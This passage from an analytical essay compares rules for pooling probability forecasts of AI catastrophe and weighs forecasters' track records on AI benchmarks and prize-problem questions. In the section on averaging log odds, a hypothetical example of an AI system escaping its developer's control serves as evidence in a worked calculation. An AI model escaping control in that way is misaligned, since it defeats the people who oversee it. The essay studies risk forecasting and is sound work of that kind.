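| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 43% (31–62%) | Constant hazard, 2035–2050 | LEAP superforecasters |
| Same | LEAP superforecasters, May–June 2026 | 50% (35–70%) | Constant hazard, 2035–2050 | LEAP experts |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Tournament superforecasters, June–October 2022 | 0.37% (0.01–0.73%) | Constant hazard, 2030–2050 | Tournament AI experts |
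| Same | Tournament AI experts, June–October 2022 | 2.7% (0.35–5%) | Constant hazard, 2030–2050 | Tournament superforecasters |
| Same | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.5% (0.08–1%) | Slow progress to 2030; constant hazard, 2030–2050 | LEAP, rapid progress |
| Same | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 3.0% (1–5%) | Rapid progress to 2030; constant hazard, 2030–2050 | LEAP, slow progress |
| Same | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.5–3.0% | Any mix of scenarios; constant hazard, 2030–2050 | Rough only: tournament AI experts |
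| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament superforecasters, June–October 2022 | 0.015% (0.0001–0.03%) | Constant hazard, 2030–2050 | Tournament AI experts |
| Same | Tournament AI experts, June–October 2022 | 0.6% (0.02–1.1%) | Constant hazard, 2030–2050 | Tournament superforecasters |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI researchers, October 2023 | 0.9% | Constant hazard for 100 years | None |
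| Same | AI researchers, October 2023 | 1.8–1.9% | Disaster follows HLMI at once; HLMI certain by 2123 | None |
| Same | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2–5% | Disaster follows AGI or HLMI at once; arrival certain eventually | None |
| AI kills all humans | Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | None; his deadline is about 2036 | None |

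## Rules for combining many probabilities into one

Nearly every figure in that table began as a median because most of the studies published medians. Another pooling rule could have produced a very different number from the same answers. The rules diverge most when some people give tiny probabilities and others give large ones, which is normal for estimates of AI risk.

### Five forecasts, five rules

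Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 66.1% / 5 = 13.2%.

The median of the five forecasts is 5%. A trimmed mean drops the same number of forecasts from the top and bottom before averaging the rest. Without the 0.1% and 50% forecasts, the remaining three average 5.3%.

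The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). The pooled odds are

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o). Here the five odds are 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0358, which is a probability of 3.5%. This rule also goes by the name of logarithmic pool, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

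Extremizing is an extra step after pooling. The analyst raises the pooled odds to a power, a, that is greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With a = 1.5, the odds of 0.0358 become 0.0068, a probability of 0.7%.

| Rule | Original five forecasts | Lowest forecast cut to 0.0001% | Lowest forecast cut to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
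| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| The same, extremized (a = 1.5) | 0.7% | 0.09% | 0% |

Every row in the first column combines the same five forecasts, yet the top figure is about twenty times the bottom one. In the second column, the most sceptical forecaster's estimate changes from one in a thousand to one in a million, which lowers the mean by 0.02 percentage points and cuts the geometric figure by three-quarters.

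A forecast of exactly zero has odds of zero, so the product is zero and the other four people's forecasts have no effect. A forecast of 100% makes the pooled figure 100%, and if one person gives 0% and another 100%, the pooled figure is undefined. This matters in practice because about one researcher in twenty in the 2023 Expert Survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at or near 0%, and a single exact zero among the 1,321 answers would make the pooled figure zero.

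Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with a fixed floor, but the result then depends heavily on the floor they choose. If the lowest of the five forecasts is 0% and the analyst raises it to 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the geometric mean is 5.4%, 3.5% or 2.2%, respectively.

### The case for averaging probabilities

The linear pool is the right rule if you believe that one of the forecasters has a roughly correct model of the world but you have no idea which. Each forecaster then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so by the law of total probability, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% + … + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* bases its case against the geometric mean partly on this argument.

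The same essay shows that when log odds are averaged, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes may not add up to 100%. Three experts consider outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. The first gives A 50% and the others 25% each, the second favours B in the same way, and the third favours C. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, a total of 97.5%. The median gives each 25%, a total of 75%. Only the mean gives each a third. Anyone who pools separate forecasts for accidents, misuse and takeover, and then adds them up, will have the same problem.

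Rescaling the three figures to add up to 100% would raise the pooled chance of A from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone had also asked about B and C.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites earlier work showing that, with more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that leaves unanimous forecasts unchanged and lets the pooled probability of an event depend only on the forecasts for that event.

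### The case for averaging log odds

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is external Bayesianity, which means that if all forecasters agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control, and all five forecasters agree that such an incident is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster's odds triple. The geometric mean of the odds therefore triples too, and the pooled probability rises from 3.5% to 9.7% in either order.

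If a group pools forecasts by taking their mean, the result depends on whether it updates before or after pooling. Updating the pooled 13.2% gives 31.4%, but averaging the five updated forecasts gives 23.4%. The group therefore doesn't behave like one consistent reasoner.

Defenders of the mean have a good answer to this, which is that the inconsistency comes from keeping the forecasters' weights equal after the incident. The forecaster at 50% had more reason to expect the incident than the one at 0.1%, so it is also evidence that the 50% forecaster has the better model. If the analyst reweights people by how strongly they expected the incident, the 50% forecaster's share rises from 20% to 32%, and the average of the updated forecasts becomes 31.4% too.

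Neyman and Roughgarden also match each rule to a scoring method. Someone who knows nothing about AI but must submit one forecast could copy one of the five at random. Under the Brier score, submitting the mean beats that random choice by 0.035 on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger gain. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, the geometric mean, 3.5%, guarantees the largest average gain, 0.137.

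The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme probabilities. If the catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% get almost the same Brier score, but logarithmic penalties of 6.9 and 13.8. Choosing between the pools partly means deciding whether the difference between two such forecasts should count. This is awkward for AI risk, because few people can reliably tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

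### Why an average can be too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated, because its probabilities are not extreme enough.

Averaging can understate the probability of an event when forecasters have different information. For example, an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each get an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts either 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time because two independent clues point the same way.

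Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined probability further from 50%. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and squaring those gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, though, 80% would have been right and any extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

Ranjan and Gneiting propose adjusting the averaged forecasts using a curve fitted to past outcomes. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes trimming instead, on the grounds that the linear pool becomes more underconfident as forecasters' opinions spread out.

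Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, distinguish two causes of underconfidence. The first is that probabilities are bounded at 0% and 100%. If the best estimate is 1%, a careless forecaster can be too high by up to 99 points but too low by only one, so random error pulls the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the average of log odds. The second cause affects all three rules. Sensible forecasters know that others have information they lack, so they give a probability closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. Combining the forecasts pools that information but leaves each forecaster's adjustment towards 50% in place.

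The formula p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a) adjusts a probability p by raising its odds to the power a. Baron and colleagues were surprised to find that the best value of a in their tournament data was above 1. They later found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were far too extreme.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) merges pooling and extremizing into one formula with a single adjustable number. The formula was more accurate than several widely used rules on data from more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events.

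In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) studied theoretically which rule does best in the worst case when the analyst doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. They assumed only that each extra expert adds less than the one before. They compared each rule's gain in accuracy over the prior, an uninformed starting estimate, with the gain that someone with all the experts' information would achieve. With five experts, picking one at random achieves at least 20% of that full gain, while the mean achieves at least 34% and an extremized mean at least 41%.

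Their version of extremizing moves the mean away from the prior, not away from 50%:

pooled estimate = mean + (d − 1) × (mean − prior).

The best d approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the panel grows. For the five forecasts above, a d of 1.73 would turn 13.2% into 22% with a prior of 1%, or into 8% with a prior of 20%. A prior of 50% would give minus 14%, which isn't a probability. The formula can go below zero because the theorem covers estimates of any quantity, such as economic growth.

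### Tests on resolved questions

Theory doesn't settle which rule to use, so people have tested the rules on questions with known answers. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, relying mostly on the geopolitical data that Satopää and colleagues used. On that data, it beat both the mean and the median even without extremizing. An older experiment with eleven groups of four people and 100 trivia questions found little difference between the mean and the geometric mean, but its forecasts all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ much.

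A commenter, Simon M, responded with a comparison on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier, newer forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, same weights | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| The same, extremized (a = 2.5) | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
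| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean beat the mean, but the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. Every rule that gave newer forecasts more weight did better than any rule with equal weights. The gap between rules was smaller on 330 more recent questions, where the weighted Brier scores were 0.090 for the geometric mean, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean.

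Extremizing with a power of 2.5 slightly improved one of the Brier scores but worsened both logarithmic scores. Sevilla then tried 1.5, which scored best. Simon M objected that some power will always look good in hindsight unless a crowd is already perfectly calibrated, and that Metaculus users had been markedly underconfident before 2020 but hardly at all since. When he chose the power from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, as a real forecaster would have to, the result was almost indistinguishable from the plain geometric mean over the last 200 or so questions. Sevilla still came to recommend extremizing, tentatively, after reading Neyman and Roughgarden.

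Another critic suspected that the geometric mean scored better because it usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean, which helps when a crowd is underconfident. Sevilla checked by extremizing both rules, using the power that worked best for each. They tied on the Brier score, and the geometric mean did slightly better on the logarithmic score.

A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation in which experts all watch the same stream of news, but each stops at a random moment and reports a calibrated forecast. The last expert to stop knows the most and, on average, has the most extreme forecast. Averaging log odds gives that expert more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it performed better over a wide range of settings. The simulation had no underconfidence for extremizing to correct, because the last expert to stop knew everything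 the others knew.

### Do these results carry over to AI risk?

Most of this evidence comes from questions unlike AI catastrophe. The Metaculus comparison, for instance, used a scale from 1% to 99%, so it can't show which rule best handles forecasts of 0.1% or 0.0001%. For AI risk, the choice of rule matters most at these very low probabilities.

The nature of the disagreement is different too. Extremizing works when forecasters hold separate pieces of information, like the two clues above. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration had shared what they knew and still finished with medians of 0.12% and 20%, because they disagreed about how the world works. Here is what happens to those two medians, treated as two forecasts:

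| Rule | Pooled risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| The same, extremized (a = 1.5) | 0.2% |

The extremized figure is within a factor of two of the sceptics' own estimate. Accepting it means treating the concerned group's 20% as a second, independent piece of evidence against catastrophe, because 20% is below 50%. The same rule would combine two people's forecasts of 20% into 11%, which makes sense only if each person had started near 50% and found a different reason for optimism.

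The main difficulty with extremizing is choosing the starting point. Baron and colleagues assume that forecasters who lack information move towards 50%, but a superforecaster who lacks information about extinction probably moves towards the historical record, in which it has never happened. If two people start from 1% and separate evidence moves each of them to 5%, the combined evidence justifies about 22%. Extremizing away from 50% with a = 1.5 would instead lower their 5% to 1.2%. Extremizing could therefore be appropriate, but doing it from 50% could move the estimate in the wrong direction.

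There is also no way to fit the power to data, because that would take a good number of resolved questions about catastrophes. A power of 1.5 turns the geometric mean's 3.5% into 0.7%, while a power of 0.5, which would suit an overconfident crowd, turns it into 16%. The method that did best on geopolitics depends on this power, so extremizing published AI risk figures seems hard to justify.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean is less clear-cut. The mean is the natural rule if the camps hold rival models and one is roughly right, but careless high answers can raise it a lot. A commenter on the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since one careless answer of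 "one in a billion" can sharply lower a whole panel's combined estimate. The median resists both kinds of error but ignores how far away the other answers are.

Weighting the groups equally is also a choice. With the adversarial collaboration's medians, equal weights give an average of 10.1%, but a reader who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of having the right model should get 2.1%. The weight each group deserves depends on its track record.

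### Expected harm

The mean has its clearest advantage in decisions about how much to spend on prevention, because these usually require the expected harm, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by its size.

If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the expected death toll is 800 million multiplied by the average of their probabilities. The average of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% is 13.2%, which gives about 106 million deaths. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 28 million. If the most sceptical forecaster moved from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the expected toll should fall by only about 160,000, because that forecaster's scenario contributed very little to it. Under the geometric mean, it would fall by about 20 million.

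The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in reply to Sevilla, using a choice between a sure gain of 10 and an uncertain gain of 500. One expert gives the larger gain a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the mean and about 5 under the geometric mean, so only the mean favors taking it. Ord thought the mean was right, because a 10% chance from one of two credible experts is enough to make the gamble worthwhile, however low the other's estimate is.

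But the mean of probabilities isn't always the right input, even for a decision. In Ord's other example, one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. The expected lifespans are about 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the annual risks instead gives 5.05%, which implies a lifespan of only about 20 years. Someone who cares how long the institution lasts should work out the lifespan under each expert's view and average those.

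In the 2023 Expert Survey, the researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. A planner who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher believes.

### Combining whole timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone are harder to pool, because each person's forecast is a curve, with a probability for every year. Respondents to the Expert Survey gave three points on that curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then took the mean of all the curves at each year. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts tested how much each step affected the result.

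A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years from the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, an error of a factor of 777 in odds. Adamczewski tried a different measure of fit, and then flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the pooled forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

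The pooling rule greatly changed the shape of the forecast. The median starts below the mean in the early years and overtakes it later, so it gives a more confident forecast, with less probability on very early or very late dates. In the raw answers, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3% and the median was 10%. For twenty years, the figures were 34.7% and 30%. For the automation of all occupations within twenty years, they were 12.3% and 2%. Yet the years in which the probabilities of HLMI and full automation reach 50% hardly changed under Adamczewski's preferred methods.

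Averaging the years instead of the probabilities did not work because a few enormous answers distorted the mean. Among respondents who estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000.

The geometric mean of odds also failed, because in almost any year many people's curves are practically at 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could apply it only after clipping extreme values. Raising values below 10% to 10% and lowering values above 90% to 90% made it roughly match the ordinary mean. With the same clipping, the geometric mean of odds for the five forecasts is 14.7%, close to their ordinary mean of 13.2%. Using the ordinary mean therefore has roughly the same effect as raising every forecast under 10% to about 10% before taking the geometric mean of odds.

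| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The bottom row combines the two questions, yet it reaches 80% earlier than either of the other rows because it uses the median. A sizeable minority thought full automation very unlikely for centuries. Their answers keep the mean below 80% until 2843, but a minority alone can't keep the median below that level.

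Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. He chose it partly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities. He was more confident that any summary should show the disagreement among respondents. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

This affects the estimates for 2040. Tying the researchers' 5% risk over a century to the arrival of HLMI gave 1.8–1.9% by 2040, using the mean curve for tasks. The combined median curve is at or below 20% in 2040 and above 80% by 2123, so the same method gives at most 0.20 / 0.80 × 5% = 1.25%. Much of that reduction presumably comes from adding the occupations question, not from using the median.

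### Convert first, then pool

Whatever the rule, an analyst should first convert each person's answer to a probability for the same event and year. For a conditional forecast, this includes multiplying it by the person's own probability for the condition.

Two forecasters might both put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. One thinks nearly all of that risk falls before 2040, which implies about 10% by then, while the other puts the risk before 2040 at 0.1%. Every rule pools their answers for 2100 to 10%, and assuming a constant hazard from the end of 2026 turns that into 2.0% by 2040. Pooling their 2040 estimates directly gives 5% with the mean and 1% with the geometric mean. The 2.0% is an artefact of assuming a constant hazard, which neither forecaster believes in.

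The order of averaging and converting matters even if every forecaster believes in a constant hazard. If one person gives 2% by 2100 and another 60%, converting their mean of 31% gives 6.8% by 2040, while converting each answer first gives a mean of 8.1%. With an odd number of forecasters, the median is the same in either order, because applying the same conversion to everyone keeps the middle forecaster in the middle. That isn't guaranteed when forecasters expect the danger at different times, and readers can't tell from the published medians alone whether they do.

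## Track records and how much weight each group deserves

Equal weights are only a starting point, because a group that has forecast well before may deserve more trust than one that hasn't. The best evidence so far comes from the 2022 tournament, where the people who estimated the risk of extinction also answered short-term questions that have since resolved.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the total apparently counts each deadline separately). They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its September 2025 accuracy study. The most and least accurate groups of participants were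 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Pooling forecasts mattered more than which group made them. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals didn't beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. The pooled median didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions suited such rules because they asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

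On AI, both groups were badly wrong in the same direction. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
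| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. If they count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. If they were independent, Bayes' rule would allow the four ratios to be multiplied, which would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

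On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. An overall score averages the two fields, so it is a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust.

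The study also compared accuracy in predicting real-world events with views on long-term risk, and the correlations so far are all close to zero. Hadshar, by contrast, had found that people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to be less worried.

### Newer tests of the panel

Forecasts by the institute's standing panel, LEAP, have also mostly been too low. One test uses the time horizon for software tasks measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert three hours. When the panel's Wave 8 survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three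 days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

By May, the public's forecast for December was therefore already too low, and the other two had nearly been reached. In late October, Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a personal forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. The final figure may not be very precise. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when METR gave an earlier model a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D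 were also getting harder to measure.

Half of all outcomes should exceed a good median forecast, so one low forecast proves little. Todd, who sits on the panel, lists several:

- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems: Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. AI reached 94% by September.
- LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test: Todd's 23% for the end of 2026 was again well above average, and AI had reached 53% a year early.
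- Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025: most forecasters expected 4%, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic: superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July.

If the four measures were unrelated, all four forecasts would miss on the same side by luck one time in 16, though better models raise all four measures together. Todd also chose which forecasts to list. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

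Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the idea that AI is progressing faster than forecast. Using data from inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the aggressive *AI 2027* scenario implied. The panel's benchmark forecasts were still too low, since Naam's finding concerns research tasks rather than benchmarks. But it suggests that fast-rising test scores can overstate how quickly AI's practical abilities, and perhaps its dangers, are growing.

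### The Millennium Prize question

The panel's biggest surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The 277 experts gave medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of them gave 30% or less for 2040, and a tenth gave 10% or less. Low forecasters often argued that current kinds of AI could apply known techniques but not invent new concepts.

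Within about a year, AI had solved two of the problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Specialists in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

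Neither proof has resolved the panel's question. Under the rules, which Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also be ready to agree that its part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him, so the Riemann proof should pass that test.

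Because of the two-year wait, a solution had to be in print by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so that version of the question will almost certainly resolve No. Someone who said 0% because they thought AI could never do such mathematics will then get a perfect score, even though AI did it more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 version can resolve Yes only if publication and the prize decision are both quick. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far, and its president says it hasn't decided what to do about a proof found largely by AI.

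The 2040 version of the question will probably resolve Yes because it leaves plenty of time. If it does, a forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49, and the median forecast of 60% would get 0.16. An expert at the 75th percentile, who said 81%, gave Yes 2.7 times the probability that an expert who said 30% did, so trust should shift toward the first expert by about that factor. The result can't show whether experts or superforecasters are better forecasters as groups, because their medians for 2030 were nearly identical, at 20.4% and 20.5%.

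A missed forecast counts against the researchers in the Expert Survey. Todd reports that in December 2024 their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters in June 2026. It requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Because Alpöge directed the early work, the same proof could resolve LEAP's question Yes and leave the Metaculus question open.

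### From short-term accuracy to rare harms

Mistakes about the speed of AI progress affect risk estimates mainly through timing. In the earlier conversion that tied the researchers' 10% to the arrival of HLMI, just under half of the risk fell before 2040. All of it would fall before 2040 if HLMI were certain to arrive by then. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress should therefore raise their figures too, but that alone wouldn't close the gap with the experts. Even when the tournament's organisers told both groups to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' median estimate for extinction was six times the superforecasters'. Most of their disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which benchmark scores don't test.

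Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do little to show which group forecasts better. The tournament's converted figures for 2040 are 0.37% for superforecasters and 2.7% for AI experts, so a safe outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.02 to 1. A reader who had weighted the groups equally should then give the superforecasters 50.6% of the weight and the experts 49.4%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 127 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, all ending without a disaster.

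More common events would give faster feedback, but Karger and colleagues note that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a Yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Like the benchmarks, this question tests views about the technology rather than about mass death.

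### Looking for more informative questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for near-term questions that are more informative about extinction. A conditional tree is a branching diagram in which the chance of each event depends on the events before it. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which plausible events would most change their estimate that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecasts if it did or didn't happen.

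As in the adversarial collaboration, a good question is one with a large expected revision, meaning that learning the answer would change the forecast a lot on average. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that figure to 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the figure falls to 0.67%, so the expected revision is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.6 percentage points. An event with a 0.1% chance has an expected revision of only about 0.1 points, even though it would raise the figure to 50%.

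McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions, which came from interviews, with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 platform questions. Among questions for 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones. For 2050–2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

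The highest-rated question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. It got 6.34% of the maximum possible score, while the highest-rated platform question got 0.28%. A question for 2030 about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life got 3.55%. It would resolve Yes if, for example, AI kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The superforecasters cared more than the experts about concrete harms like these, and less about whether researchers had aligned AI. Harms made up 20% of the topics from the interviews but only 7% of those on the platforms.

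The factor of nine is less impressive than it sounds because it compares small amounts, and even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The 13 questions had also been filtered, whereas the platform questions were simply popular. The scores depend on how eight fairly sceptical people predicted they would react, and they may react differently in 2030. Still, platforms that want their resolved questions to be informative about extinction risk could start by asking more about harm and less about milestones.

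### Weighting forecasters by performance

With enough resolved questions, an analyst could weight each forecaster by accuracy. The best-known procedure is risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical method. Experts give ranges for quantities whose true values only the analyst knows, and the analyst gives each expert two scores. The calibration score measures how well the ranges match the true values. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

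In this example, three invented experts each gave a median and a 90% range for 20 quantities. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value should fall below the range, nine between its bottom and the median, nine between the median and its top, and one above it. The calibration score is the approximate probability, from a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from that pattern by chance as the expert did. For each expert, the true values split evenly between the high and low sides.

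| Expert | Values outside the range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Forecast of a catastrophe by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 83% | 1% |
| B | 6 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 17% | 5% |
| C | 12 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 0% | 20% |

The weighted forecast is 0.83 × 1% + 0.17 × 5% = 1.7%, while equal weights would give 8.7%. Expert C is confident and usually wrong, so the method is right to give C no weight. But the other two experts' weights depend heavily on a few answers. If two of B's six misses, one high and one low, had fallen inside B's range, B's calibration score would have been 0.62, B's weight would have risen to 55%, and the weighted forecast would have nearly doubled to 3.2%.

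Equal weights do about as well as weights based on track records when forecasters are similar in skill or the analyst has few questions to judge them by. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The ideal weights, 60% and 40%, give a pooled variance of 0.60, and equal weights give 0.625. An analyst who misjudges who is better and swaps the ideal weights gets 0.70. If the variances were 1 and 9, equal weights would give 2.5 and the ideal weights 0.9, so finding out who is better would be more useful.

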